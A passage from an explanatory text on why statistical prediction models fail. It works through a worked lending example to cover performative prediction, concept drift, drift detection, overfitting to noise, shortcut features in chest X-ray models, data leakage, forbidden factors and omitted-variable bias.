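The stable point differs from the optimum, which is the model with the smallest error on the cases that result from using it. In Perdomo and colleagues' formulas, the stable point is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε). Here the optimal model predicts that 66.7% of the risky group will default, and 63.3% do. Although it overstates their risk, its mean squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's (0.2333 against 0.2344), because it moves the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes outcomes easier to predict. A bank that cared only about accuracy would therefore prefer the optimal model, even though it causes more defaults among risky borrowers.

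Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the penalty is smooth and sufficiently curved and a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the population. In the coin example, each round of retraining removes four-fifths of the remaining distance. If the population responds too strongly, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so each retraining reverses the previous prediction. Traffic forecasts could behave this way if drivers avoided a road when congestion was forecast and returned when a clear road was forecast.

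They also model applicants who adjust their records to get a better prediction, without becoming more likely to repay. Each applicant changes each factor in proportion to its weight, and by more if changes are easier to make. Suppose the invented lender's applicants change each factor by one-tenth of its weight, lowering their recorded debt by 0.3 and raising their recorded savings by 0.2. Every prediction falls by 1.3 while losses stay the same, so the lender underestimates each loss by $130. Refitting adds 1.3 to the formula, which brings the error back to 4 and leaves the applicants with no gain from their effort. The new model is stable because applicants respond to the weights, which refitting did not change.

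The theory doesn't cover all concept drift. It assumes that the same model produces the same population whenever it is deployed, which excludes recessions and gradual change. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that the theory relies on assumptions about how smoothly the data respond and leaves out what the people concerned want. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) objects that the framework compares models only with each other and never with having no model. In the coin example, a bank that compared only models would overlook the rise in defaults from 60% to 62.5%.

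Good predictions do not answer that objection. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that one can find predictors that shape outcomes and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. It also discusses whether such predictors are worth having.

### How common are changed equations?

The most direct evidence comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They took five datasets of records in rows and columns, from the US census and from traffic measurements, trained models on one population (usually a state or city) and tested them on another. They compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations, and used a decomposition method to attribute each drop in accuracy to covariate shift or to a changed equation. In 169 pairs of populations, accuracy fell by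 more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of these, a changed equation accounted for over half the drop. (The paper's introduction gives the share as 80%.)

The individual cases vary a good deal:

| Prediction task | Training → test population | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
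| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Only the last row is a comparison over time, and there the changed equation accounts for little of a fairly small drop. The study is therefore strong evidence that a model fitted in one place can fail in another because the relation differs, but much weaker evidence that relations in one place change quickly. The headline percentage covers only pairs with a large drop, so it isn't the share of all moves that involve a changed equation.

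The relation between factors and outcome can change for some cases and stay the same for others. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared California with Puerto Rico and found that the relation differed most among college-educated people in business and education jobs. They suspect that many such differences come from unrecorded economic and political conditions. If so, a missing factor is causing what looks like drift.

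*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in 2025) expands the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in the relation between factors and outcome are again the most common shift, and methods designed to be robust do no better than ordinary ones. This is unsurprising, because a robust method still learns from the training population. If borrowers with the same records behave differently elsewhere, those records may contain nothing that would predict the difference.

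Across 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, including some in finance and healthcare, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* found that the loss of accuracy was strongly related to the change in how common the outcome was. This is compatible with the result from Liu, Wang and colleagues, since a change in the outcome rate often accompanies a changed equation, as in the high-debt example above. But the two studies disagree about whether accuracy in training predicts accuracy elsewhere. TableShift found a linear trend, while Liu, Wang and colleagues found a weak relationship where changed equations dominated. The choice of tasks probably affects the result, so neither pattern is a safe assumption for a new application.

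Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest test of change over time, in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They applied four kinds of model to 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations they ran 20,000 simulated deployments, training on one year of data up to a random date and testing on data from a random later date. They compared the mean squared error at the later date with the error at the time of training, and report that models degraded in 91% of combinations. They don't say what counts as degradation, so the figure could include slight declines as well as severe ones. If the declines were large, the finding is more worrying because the datasets contained no abrupt changes.

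Vela and colleagues consider this "ageing" a separate phenomenon from concept drift. Their best argument is that two models can age differently on the same data. On one dataset, a neural network performed well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model stayed accurate. If both models used the same factors, any change in the relation between the factors and the outcome was the same for both, so it can't fully explain the difference.

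The decomposition suggests a simpler account, in which this kind of ageing is misfit combined with covariate shift and needs no separate category. A model can be wrong about cases that were rare in its training data, and its error grows when such cases become common, as with the straight line fitted to a curve in the previous section. Random forests, one of the four kinds of model, show how this can happen. They predict averages of outcomes from the training data, so they can never predict a share price above the highest one they were fitted to. If the share rose steadily past that price, their error would grow even if tomorrow's price depended on today's exactly as before.

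Some of Vela and colleagues' results look like changes in the relation between factors and outcome. When they refitted a model of hospital waiting times on successive three-month windows, the weights of the patients' age and sex moved between positive, negative and zero. Some of this variation is presumably chance, since short windows contain fewer cases. Longer windows reduce the chance variation but include older data, and Vela and colleagues give no general rule for balancing the two. In one weather example, a network trained on three months of data had larger seasonal swings in error than the same network trained on a full year.

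### How a drift detector works

A drift detector is a procedure that raises an alarm when a model's errors become more frequent than chance would explain. One of the simplest, the drift detection method (DDM), needs a record of whether each successive prediction was right, for instance whether a borrower defaulted as predicted.

After i cases, DDM computes the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard error, which is the typical size of its chance variation:

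$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}.$$

If the model and the world stay the same, p_i settles down and s_i shrinks. DDM therefore stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest, usually ignoring the first 30 cases. It issues a warning when

$$p_i + s_i \ge p_{min} + 2s_{min}$$

and declares drift when the sum reaches p_min + 3s_min. The lender then fits a new model to the cases that have arrived since the warning, and the detector starts again from zero.

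Suppose the lender's model has been wrong on 10% of 1,000 loans. The standard error is about 0.0095, so the warning level is 0.119 and the drift level is 0.128. If the equation then changes and errors arrive at a rate of exactly 20% on new loans, the warning comes after about 106 new outcomes and the declaration of drift after about 239. Because p_i is an average over the whole history, a long stable period slows detection. After 10,000 loans with a 10% error rate, the warning takes about 310 new outcomes and the declaration of drift about 640. ADWIN, another common detector, avoids this by keeping a window of recent cases and dropping the older part whenever its average differs too much from that of the newer part.

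Waiting for outcomes delays detection much more than either method does. If the lender makes 100 loans a month and learns the outcome of each after a year, the 239 outcomes take about 14 months to arrive. By then it has made more than 1,400 loans with the old model. The lender could monitor the factors instead and get a result the same day, but this detects covariate shift and would completely miss the swapped weights described earlier.

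An alarm also does not establish that the equation has changed, since a move to more uncertain borrowers raises the error rate of even a perfectly correct model. Conversely, DDM raises no alarm when a change happens to offset an existing misfit, because the error falls, as it did for the debt-only formula when debt came to matter less. DDM also has no data on refused applicants. Fagan imagines judges who jail every defendant of above-average height, so that nobody ever learns how tall defendants would behave if released. Similarly, if the applicants a lender refuses have become safe, no detector that depends on outcomes can detect the change.

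### Innovation as a limit on prediction

Fagan argues that no improvement in machine learning can remove errors of this kind, because people keep doing new things. He starts from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's two conditions for learning, that there must be a detectable regularity and that it must persist in the context where the learner applies it. Innovation breaks both conditions, since a new action is absent from the records. Adding factors doesn't help, because a model needs an input to compute an output and a spontaneous act has none. In Fagan's example, if Ke Jie, a champion at the board game go, changed the rules so that players could capture pieces only at the edges of the board, he would easily beat the program AlphaGo until it had retrained.

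Fagan supports the existence of truly spontaneous action with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but he does not address the fact that individual events can be unpredictable while their averages stay stable. A borrower's spontaneous decision to quit a job is part of the noise if such decisions are as common as before. Innovation limits a prediction model only when it changes the average outcome for given factor values, which much innovation does, but not all.

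Fagan discusses the obvious reply, that models can be retrained. They can add factors, drop others and adjust weights, and he expects this to work for a while before the models become obsolete in ways nobody imagined. The error that remains after retraining depends on how fast the world changes compared with how fast outcomes arrive. Suppose the true weight of debt rises by 0.1 a month and the lender refits every month to the latest 12 months of completed loans, each of which took a year to complete. The lender made those loans 18 months ago on average, so the fitted weight is 1.8 too low and the mean squared error is 3.2 above its minimum. If outcomes were known at once, the excess would be under 0.4. With the year's delay, the excess would be 1.4 even if the lender could fit the model to an unlimited number of loans made on a single day a year ago.

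The arithmetic is similar for sudden changes. If an innovation raises the weight of debt by 2 and the lender takes 15 months to detect and repair the fault, the excess error is 4 during those months and roughly zero afterwards. One such innovation per decade adds an average of 0.5 to the error over the decade. If innovations come more often than every 15 months, the lender never catches up. Fagan's conclusion therefore still holds as a claim about perfect prediction, but retraining makes the practical limit small wherever change is slow or outcomes arrive quickly. He similarly expects machine learning to advance in stable areas of law and struggle in fast-moving ones.

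Outcomes in criminal justice can take years to observe. Fagan notes that 2,379 of the prisoners whom Wisconsin released in 2011 reoffended within three years. A model that predicts reoffending within three years can't learn from a release until those years have passed, so even one retrained in 2014 would describe people who left prison in 2011.

Fagan infers that people and their discretion will remain central wherever novelty is common. This assumes that people cope with novelty better than a retrained model does, which his argument doesn't support. He concedes that humans can't perfectly predict the future either. A loan officer facing an unprecedented recession has no records of a similar one to learn from, and may or may not reason well about how it will affect borrowers. It would take evidence to establish whether the officer or the model makes fewer mistakes in such a period, and Fagan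 reports no comparison of the two.

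## When the model uses factors it should not

A model can also go wrong by relying on a factor it should not use. The factor may be noise, unrelated to the outcome. It may be a shortcut, which predicts well in the training and test data but fails elsewhere. It may leak the outcome because staff recorded it after the outcome had begun to show. Or it may be a sound predictor that the law forbids the organisation to use.

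Noise raises a model's error on an ordinary held-out test. Shortcuts, leaks and predictive forbidden factors lower that error, so a lender that picks its model by test error alone will tend to pick one that uses them.

### Noise

Suppose the lender has 200 past loans and adds 50 irrelevant columns to the debt and savings columns. Fitting the model gives each irrelevant column a small weight by chance, as it did earlier with the last digit of the application number.

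Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the exact cost, and credit the formula for models with fewer factors than cases to Breiman and Freedman. Suppose the factors and the noise are normally distributed, the noise has variance σ², and no relevant factor is missing. A least-squares fit of p factors to n cases then has an expected error on new cases that exceeds the irreducible error by

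$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n-p-1}.$$

With σ² = 4 and n = 200, the excess is 0.04 for debt and savings alone and 1.41 for all 52 factors. The total error rises from 4.04 to 5.41, although the lender has deleted nothing and the world has not changed. The excess is 12.9 at 152 factors and 84 at 190, far more than the error of 23 from predicting an average loss for everyone.

The formula counts relevant and irrelevant factors alike, because estimating any weight takes data. Including savings as a factor improves predictions far more than enough to justify the data needed to estimate its weight, but including the last digit never improves them enough.

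When there are more factors (p) than cases (n), the model is overparameterised, and infinitely many formulas match every past loan exactly. The usual choice is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Belkin and colleagues show that the error on new cases is infinite when p is close to n and then falls again as p grows, a pattern called double descent. With more factors, the fit spreads each chance deviation over many small weights, which have less effect on a new case.

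The second descent would not solve the lender's problem. If we recode debt and savings as two uncorrelated factors with variance 1 and apply the formula from Belkin and colleagues for more factors than cases, the lowest error is about 17.5, at about 370 factors. Spreading the weights over that many factors reduces the effect of chance deviations, but it also shrinks the weights of the two factors that matter. In their model, adding factors without limit helps when many weak factors each carry a little information and nobody can tell in advance which are useful. If the analyst can rank the factors by importance, using fewer factors than cases is best. Belkin and colleagues also report that a well-chosen penalty on large weights removes the peak, a result they credit to *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* by Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019).

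Large neural networks often fit their training data exactly, including the noise, and still predict well. Theorists call this benign overfitting. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains how it can happen in linear regression. Fitting the noise changes the formula noticeably, but mostly in directions that contribute little to the average error on new cases. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes such a model as storing all of the noise, none of which shows up in its predictions.

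The conditions for benign overfitting are demanding. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), two-layer networks trained on data with some flipped labels overfit benignly when the number of dimensions is at least of the order of n² log n. For n = 200 loans, that is roughly 200,000 factors, ignoring constants. In one dimension, the same kind of network shows "tempered" overfitting, in which the error stays above the minimum but is bounded. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) reports arguments that tempered overfitting is more realistic, with an excess error proportional to the irreducible error. For example, copying the outcome of the most similar past case gives at most twice the irreducible error when data are plentiful. Fitted noise therefore does little harm where luck has little effect on outcomes, which is not true of loan losses.

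Most decision models work on tables with far fewer columns than rows, where the harm from uninformative columns depends on the type of model. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) found that adding such columns hurt plain neural networks more than models built from decision trees. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (2023) found the same on larger datasets, except that a network with an attention mechanism, which can learn to disregard some inputs, was about as robust as boosted trees.

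Newer networks may have closed the gap. TabPFN is a pretrained network that reads a whole table of past cases and predicts new ones without further fitting. *TabPFN* (2022), which introduced the network, found it less robust to uninformative columns than boosted trees and suggested including more such columns in its training. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026), TabPFN's accuracy stayed high and stable as random columns were added. The two tests used different data and kinds of noise, so they do not measure how much it improved.

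### Shortcuts

Suppose the lender records a branch index B but not savings S, and B happens to equal −S in every training case. Then −2S equals 2B, so fitting the model gives the formula 3D + 2B. Its error is 4, the irreducible minimum, on both the training loans and held-out loans from the same dataset.

Now the lender reorganises its branches, and B still has mean 0 and variance 1 but is no longer related to savings or debt. Each prediction is off by −2S − 2B plus noise, so the error is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. A model that uses debt alone does better, with an error of 7.

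The decomposition gives the same total by a different route. The model's inputs are D and B. In training, the average outcome given these inputs was 3D + 2B, which the model matches exactly, so the misfit is zero. In deployment B carries no information and the average outcome given D and B is 4D, the same as for debt alone. The change in the equation is therefore 4D − (3D + 2B) = D − 2B, with an average square of 1 + 4 = 5. Missing savings contribute 3 and luck contributes 4, so

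$$12 = 4 + 3 + 5.$$

An applicant with D = 1 and S = 1 has an expected loss of 1. If the branch now has an index of 1, the model predicts 5 and the lender refuses a good customer.

A shortcut can still look worthwhile when it fails for many applicants. If the link between B and savings fails for a fraction q of applicants, the average error is 4 + 8q, which stays below 7 until q reaches 37.5%. A lender that tracks only its average error could therefore keep using the branch index for a long time, even though predictions for the applicants for whom the link has failed have an error of 12.

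*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes shortcuts by where the correlation comes from. Waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, so a model that sorts photographs of birds by their background is using a correlation that exists in the world. If only the waterbird photographs in a dataset carry a photographer's signature, the correlation comes from the way the data was collected. More careful sampling would remove the signature correlation, but even a perfectly representative sample would contain the background correlation, which is unwanted only because the task is to recognize the birds themselves.

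Fitting a model favors any factor that reduces the error, whatever the reason for the correlation. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) collects several explanations of why models prefer a shortcut even when better factors are available. The better factors may predict imperfectly or be harder to learn, or the shortcut may hold in so many training cases that the exceptions hardly affect the average error.

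They tested these explanations on artificial data in which they could break the correlation at will. On easy tasks, ordinary training was robust until the correlation held in about 99% of the training cases. On hard but solvable tasks, larger networks relied on the shortcut less than smaller ones. When overlapping classes made perfect prediction impossible, larger networks relied on it more, especially when few training cases broke the correlation. Lending resembles the last case because luck makes perfect prediction impossible, but artificial data with two variables are a weak basis for advice about real loans. Training settings also matter. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained in larger steps relied less on shortcuts across a range of datasets.

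Recording the right factor does not always remove the problem. If the lender had recorded savings alongside B, the two would still have corresponded exactly in every training case. The formulas 3D − 2S, 3D + 2B and 3D − S + B would therefore fit equally well, and a method that prefers small weights would choose the last. Once B became unrelated to savings and debt, that formula's error would be 6 instead of 4, although the relation between losses, debt and savings had never changed. More generally, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) prove in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* that a model can pick up spurious factors when only the mix of cases differs, provided that the training data leave out some combinations of factor values.

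They also examined a common remedy, which divides the training cases into groups and minimises the error of the worst group. This remedy can fail if a group mixes cases that follow the shortcut with cases that contradict it, because giving the whole group more influence then strengthens some of the correlations the method should weaken.

### The chest X-ray studies

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how a neural network can learn which hospital an X-ray came from and use that to predict disease. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

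AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images scored an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals but 0.815 in Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at an image, scored 0.861. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images, helped by the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right.

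Although the network's score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, it did no worse there than within either of the hospitals it had trained on. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The 0.931 came from comparing patients across hospitals, where knowing the hospital helps a great deal. That knowledge doesn't help a doctor whose patients all come from one hospital.

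Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues chose 20,000 training patients and varied only the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
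| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did at the two training hospitals and the worse it tended to do at Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each figure in the last column is imprecise, but all four unbalanced versions did significantly worse there than at the training hospitals.

Training on data from a single hospital would not have reliably avoided the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish inpatient from emergency-department X-rays without error, and the two groups had different pneumonia rates. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one manufacturer's scanners stored images with inverted colours.

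An even more extreme case arose during the Covid-19 pandemic, when several research teams trained networks on Covid-positive images from one source and Covid-negative images from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using positive images from publications and websites and negative ones from the NIH. The models lost half of their predictive performance on images from a Spanish region.

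They then looked for the cause by editing the images. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. They also checked whether the label had changed meaning, since some patients with a positive laboratory test have no visible signs in the lungs. The gap remained when they counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19.

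Testing a model at a new hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If infection rates differ between men and women in both places, a model can use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test.

A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built networks to look for particular shortcuts in Covid-19 image collections. It found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. This suggests that careful collection helps. But the networks can find only the kinds of shortcut they were built to detect, so finding none does not rule out other kinds.

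### Leakage

A factor leaks the answer if it contains information about the outcome that nobody will have when the model makes its prediction. Zech and colleagues mention the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A network trained on these images may learn to find tubes. It could then do well at every hospital and still miss the patients who need a diagnosis, because they have no tube yet.

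For the lender, suppose the file on each old loan includes collection costs, which staff recorded after the borrower fell behind. Let this factor be L = Y + e, where e is an independent error with variance 1. With debt, savings and L as inputs, the best formula is

$$0.6D - 0.4S + 0.8L,$$

and its error on held-out loans is 0.8. That should worry the lender, because even the correct formula for debt and savings has an error of 4. A model can beat the irreducible error only by having information about the borrower's luck.

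A new applicant has no collection costs yet. If the software fills in the average, 0, the formula becomes 0.6D − 0.4S, which gives a fifth of the correct prediction, and the error rises to 16.2. With a cut-off of 4, the lender would refuse about two applicants in a million instead of 18%. In the decomposition, the extra 12.2 counts as part of the change in the equation, because a recorded value of L = 0 indicated a loan with roughly average losses in training but carries no information about the loan in deployment.

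Real organisations don't know the irreducible error, so they cannot spot a leak by comparing the model's error with it. They can instead check when each value entered the record. For example, an "account status" field may be harmless if the lender copies it on the day of the application, but a leak if the database overwrites it every month.

Leakage can also happen when the factors are sound but the test data are not independent of the training data. The NIH collection has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, so a random split of the images would put many patients in both the training and test sets, and a network could score well by recognising them. Zech and colleagues split the data by patient to avoid this. Duplicate rows can cause a similar fault, as can random splits of data collected over time, which let a model train on later records than those it is tested on. These are errors in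 measuring a model's accuracy, but they also make it harder to notice when the model uses a wrong factor.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage in at least 294 publications across 17 disciplines. This count shows that the problem is widespread, but not what share of published models have it.

Some leaks occur when the data record what experts did because they already suspected the answer. The US health-records company Epic supplies hospitals with a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, found that it distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it much less well than Epic had reported. Kamran and colleagues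 (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model's accuracy fell close to chance when they counted only predictions made before clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis.

The model may have relied on traces of that suspicion, such as orders for tests and drugs, in which case its score partly repeated the doctors' own opinion. But patients are also less ill at an earlier stage, so a model that used only measurements such as temperature and blood pressure would lose accuracy too. The timing result shows that the alerts added little for patients whom doctors had not yet noticed, which is what a hospital most needs to know. Showing that the orders drove the score would require running the model on the same patients at the same moment, with and without those fields.

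### Forbidden factors

Some factors are wrong to use because a rule forbids them, even if they predict well. The Dutch tax administration used a model to select childcare-benefit applications for closer checking by staff, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Even if errors had been more common in applications from non-Dutch applicants, the model would have subjected honest people to extra suspicion because of their nationality.

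People cannot always find out whether a model uses a forbidden factor. In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin defendant challenged his sentence, which the court had imposed after seeing a computed score for his risk of reoffending. He argued that he had a right to be judged as an individual and that the score took his sex into account. The company that produced the score treated its inputs and methods as trade secrets. The state's supreme court ruled against him, stressing that the score was only one of several factors in the decision and that there was no evidence the sentencing court had specifically considered sex. To check whether predictions depend on a factor, someone has to run the model with that factor changed, which an outsider usually cannot do.

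### Deleting the factor

The obvious remedy is to delete the wrong factor and refit the model. This works for noise, where the only difficulty is telling which factors are noise. It also works for a leak, but the test result will get worse, and the organisation has to accept that the old result was inflated by the leak.

After removing a shortcut, the lender has to refit the formula. Deleting 2B from 3D + 2B leaves 3D, with an error of 8, while refitting without B gives 4D, with an error of 7. Both errors are lower than 12, the original formula's error after the branches were reorganised. But if the reorganisation never happens, removing B and refitting raises the error from 4 to 7. Whether removing B reduces the error therefore depends on a forecast about the branches, which the lender cannot get from the loan records.

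Deleting a forbidden factor may not change a model's predictions. Suppose a new rule bars lenders from considering savings, and the lender deletes S while B still equals −S. The refitted model, 3D + 2B, complies with the rule in form but gives every applicant the same prediction as before. If B had a correlation of −0.8 with savings, with the rest of its variation independent of everything else, the refitted formula would be about 3.4D + 1.4B. An applicant with savings one unit lower and the same debt would still get a prediction 1.1 higher on average, compared with 2 under the old formula. Proxies like this are hard to avoid because several weak ones, none suspicious alone, can together reveal as much as the factor the lender removed.

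The lender loses accuracy by deleting B because B carried information about savings that no other factor contained. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that deletion can reduce accuracy even when the factor adds no information. In their simplest example, the outcome is 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious factor is s = z₁ + αz₂, so s adds no information to z₁ and z₂. The training data consist of one case, with z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and an outcome of 2.

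Without s, the smallest weights that fit this case are 2 for z₁ and 0 for z₂. With s, the fit can give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each. Because s contains αz₂, the model then behaves as if z₂ had a weight of α. This weight is a guess, because the training case contains no information about z₂. The correct weight is 2. If α is between 0 and 4, it is closer to 2 than 0 is, so deleting s raises the error, but if α is −2, deleting s lowers it.

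This effect occurs only when training data are scarce. Khani and Liang assume fewer training cases than factors, and in one of their image experiments the accuracy gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew. They also trained a network on 1,000 labelled photographs of celebrities to predict whether someone was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious factor.

| Group | Share of images | Accuracy with earrings | Accuracy without |
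| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

The overall loss was one point, but deletion produced much larger gains for people who did not fit the correlation and much larger losses for those who did. In another test, Khani and Liang removed identity terms from a model that detects toxic comments. Accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments containing the word "gay" and fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Some of that loss was unavoidable, since certain comments are toxic only because of the group they refer to.

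Deleting one spurious factor can increase the weight a model gives another. In a worked example from Khani and Liang with two spurious factors, removing the second raises the weight of the first from 2/3 to 1. They also prove that even when the data are balanced so that the spurious factor and the outcome are independent, deleting the factor can raise or lower the error, depending on how the other factors vary.

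The paper's remedy keeps the accuracy without using the factor at prediction time. The full model, which uses the spurious factor, first labels many unlabelled cases. A second model then learns from these labels and the original data, without access to the factor. On the celebrity photographs, this brought overall accuracy back to 83.2%, and accuracy for people wearing only earrings was 58.7%.

If the factor is forbidden, the same method could defeat the purpose of deleting it. In the linear theory, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first, because it learns to reconstruct the deleted factor's contribution from the remaining factors. A lender could train the first model with nationality, deploy the second without it, and treat every applicant as before.

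## When the model lacks factors that matter

If a lender deletes the savings column from its data and refits its model, the predictions become less accurate. The weight of debt also changes, because debt carries some information about savings. A lender that never recorded savings is in the same position.

### How a missing factor changes the other weights

To derive both effects, split savings into a part that debt predicts and a remainder R that has no correlation with debt:

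$$S = \delta D + R.$$

Here δ is the slope of the best straight line for predicting savings from debt. Since both factors have variance 1, the slope equals their correlation, −0.5, and R has a variance of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Write β_D and β_S for the true weights of debt and savings. Substituting for S in the equation gives

$$Y = (\beta_D + \beta_S\,\delta)\,D + \beta_S R + \text{noise}.$$

A model that has only debt can use the first term but not the other two. Its best weight for debt is therefore 3 + (−2)(−0.5) = 4. Its error is 7, with 4 from luck and (−2)² × 0.75 = 3 from the remainder of savings.

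The weight moves by β_S δ, which econometricians call omitted-variable bias. The bias is zero if the missing factor has no bearing on the outcome or is uncorrelated with the factor in the model. In the table, the correlation varies while the rest of the lender's equation stays the same.

| Correlation of debt and savings | Best weight for debt alone | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
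| −0.5 | 4 | 7 |
| −0.9 | 4.8 | 4.76 |
| −1 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 |

When the model lacks savings, the more closely another factor tracks them, the more that factor's weight is distorted, but the less accuracy the model loses, because the factor substitutes better for savings. A low test error is therefore not evidence that the weights match those of the true equation.

With the cut-off of 4, the debt-only lender refuses everyone whose debt is more than one standard deviation above average. If debt and savings follow bell curves, about 5% of applicants get loans that the full formula would refuse, and the lender refuses about 3% whom the formula would accept.

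The right weight on debt is 4 for prediction but, if the invented equation is causal, 3 for the effect of paying off a unit of debt. The two differ because paying off a debt doesn't give anyone the savings that usually go with low debt. The expected loss falls by 3 only if someone else, such as a relative, provides the money. If the applicant takes it from savings, and a unit of savings is worth as many dollars as a unit of debt, the loss falls by only 1, because the drop in savings adds 2. The debt-only formula predicts a fall of 4 in both cases. A lender that relied on it and spent $350 per borrower to clear one unit of debt would expect to gain $50 each time but would lose $50.

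Recording more factors can move a weight further from its true value. Suppose income W also reduces losses, so that Y = 3D − 2S − 2W plus the same noise, and that income has a correlation of 0.5 with debt and none with savings. If the model uses debt alone, the biases from omitting savings and income cancel, and the fitted weight is exactly 3. If the lender starts recording savings but not income, the prediction error falls from 12 to about 6.7, but the weight of debt drops to about 1.7, well below its true value of 3.

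### Uncertainty that is wrong in both directions

A lender may also want to know how much a loss could differ from the prediction, for instance to decide how much money to hold in reserve. According to the result from Gruber and colleagues mentioned earlier, a model that lacks a factor can understate this uncertainty for some cases and overstate it for others.

Suppose the lender records both debt and savings but not whether borrowers are employees or self-employed. Employment type makes no difference to the average loss, but the noise has a variance of 2 for employees and 12 for the self-employed, who make up 20% of borrowers. The average variance is still 4, so the lender draws an interval of about 3.9 on either side of each prediction and expects it to contain 95% of losses. If the noise in each group follows a bell curve, the interval contains over 99% of employees' losses but only 74%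 of self-employed borrowers' losses. Coverage across all borrowers is about 94%, so the problem would barely show in an overall check.

Employment type isn't a missing factor under the earlier definition, because the average outcome doesn't depend on it. Gruber and colleagues point out that ordinary training would leave such a factor out of the model even if the data contained it, because it doesn't improve the predictions themselves. A lender that cares about the spread of losses has to look for such factors separately.

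### The asthma rule

In the 1990s a project based at the University of Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 US hospitals. About 11% of these patients died. The models used facts such as age, temperature, blood tests and a history of asthma to predict who would survive.

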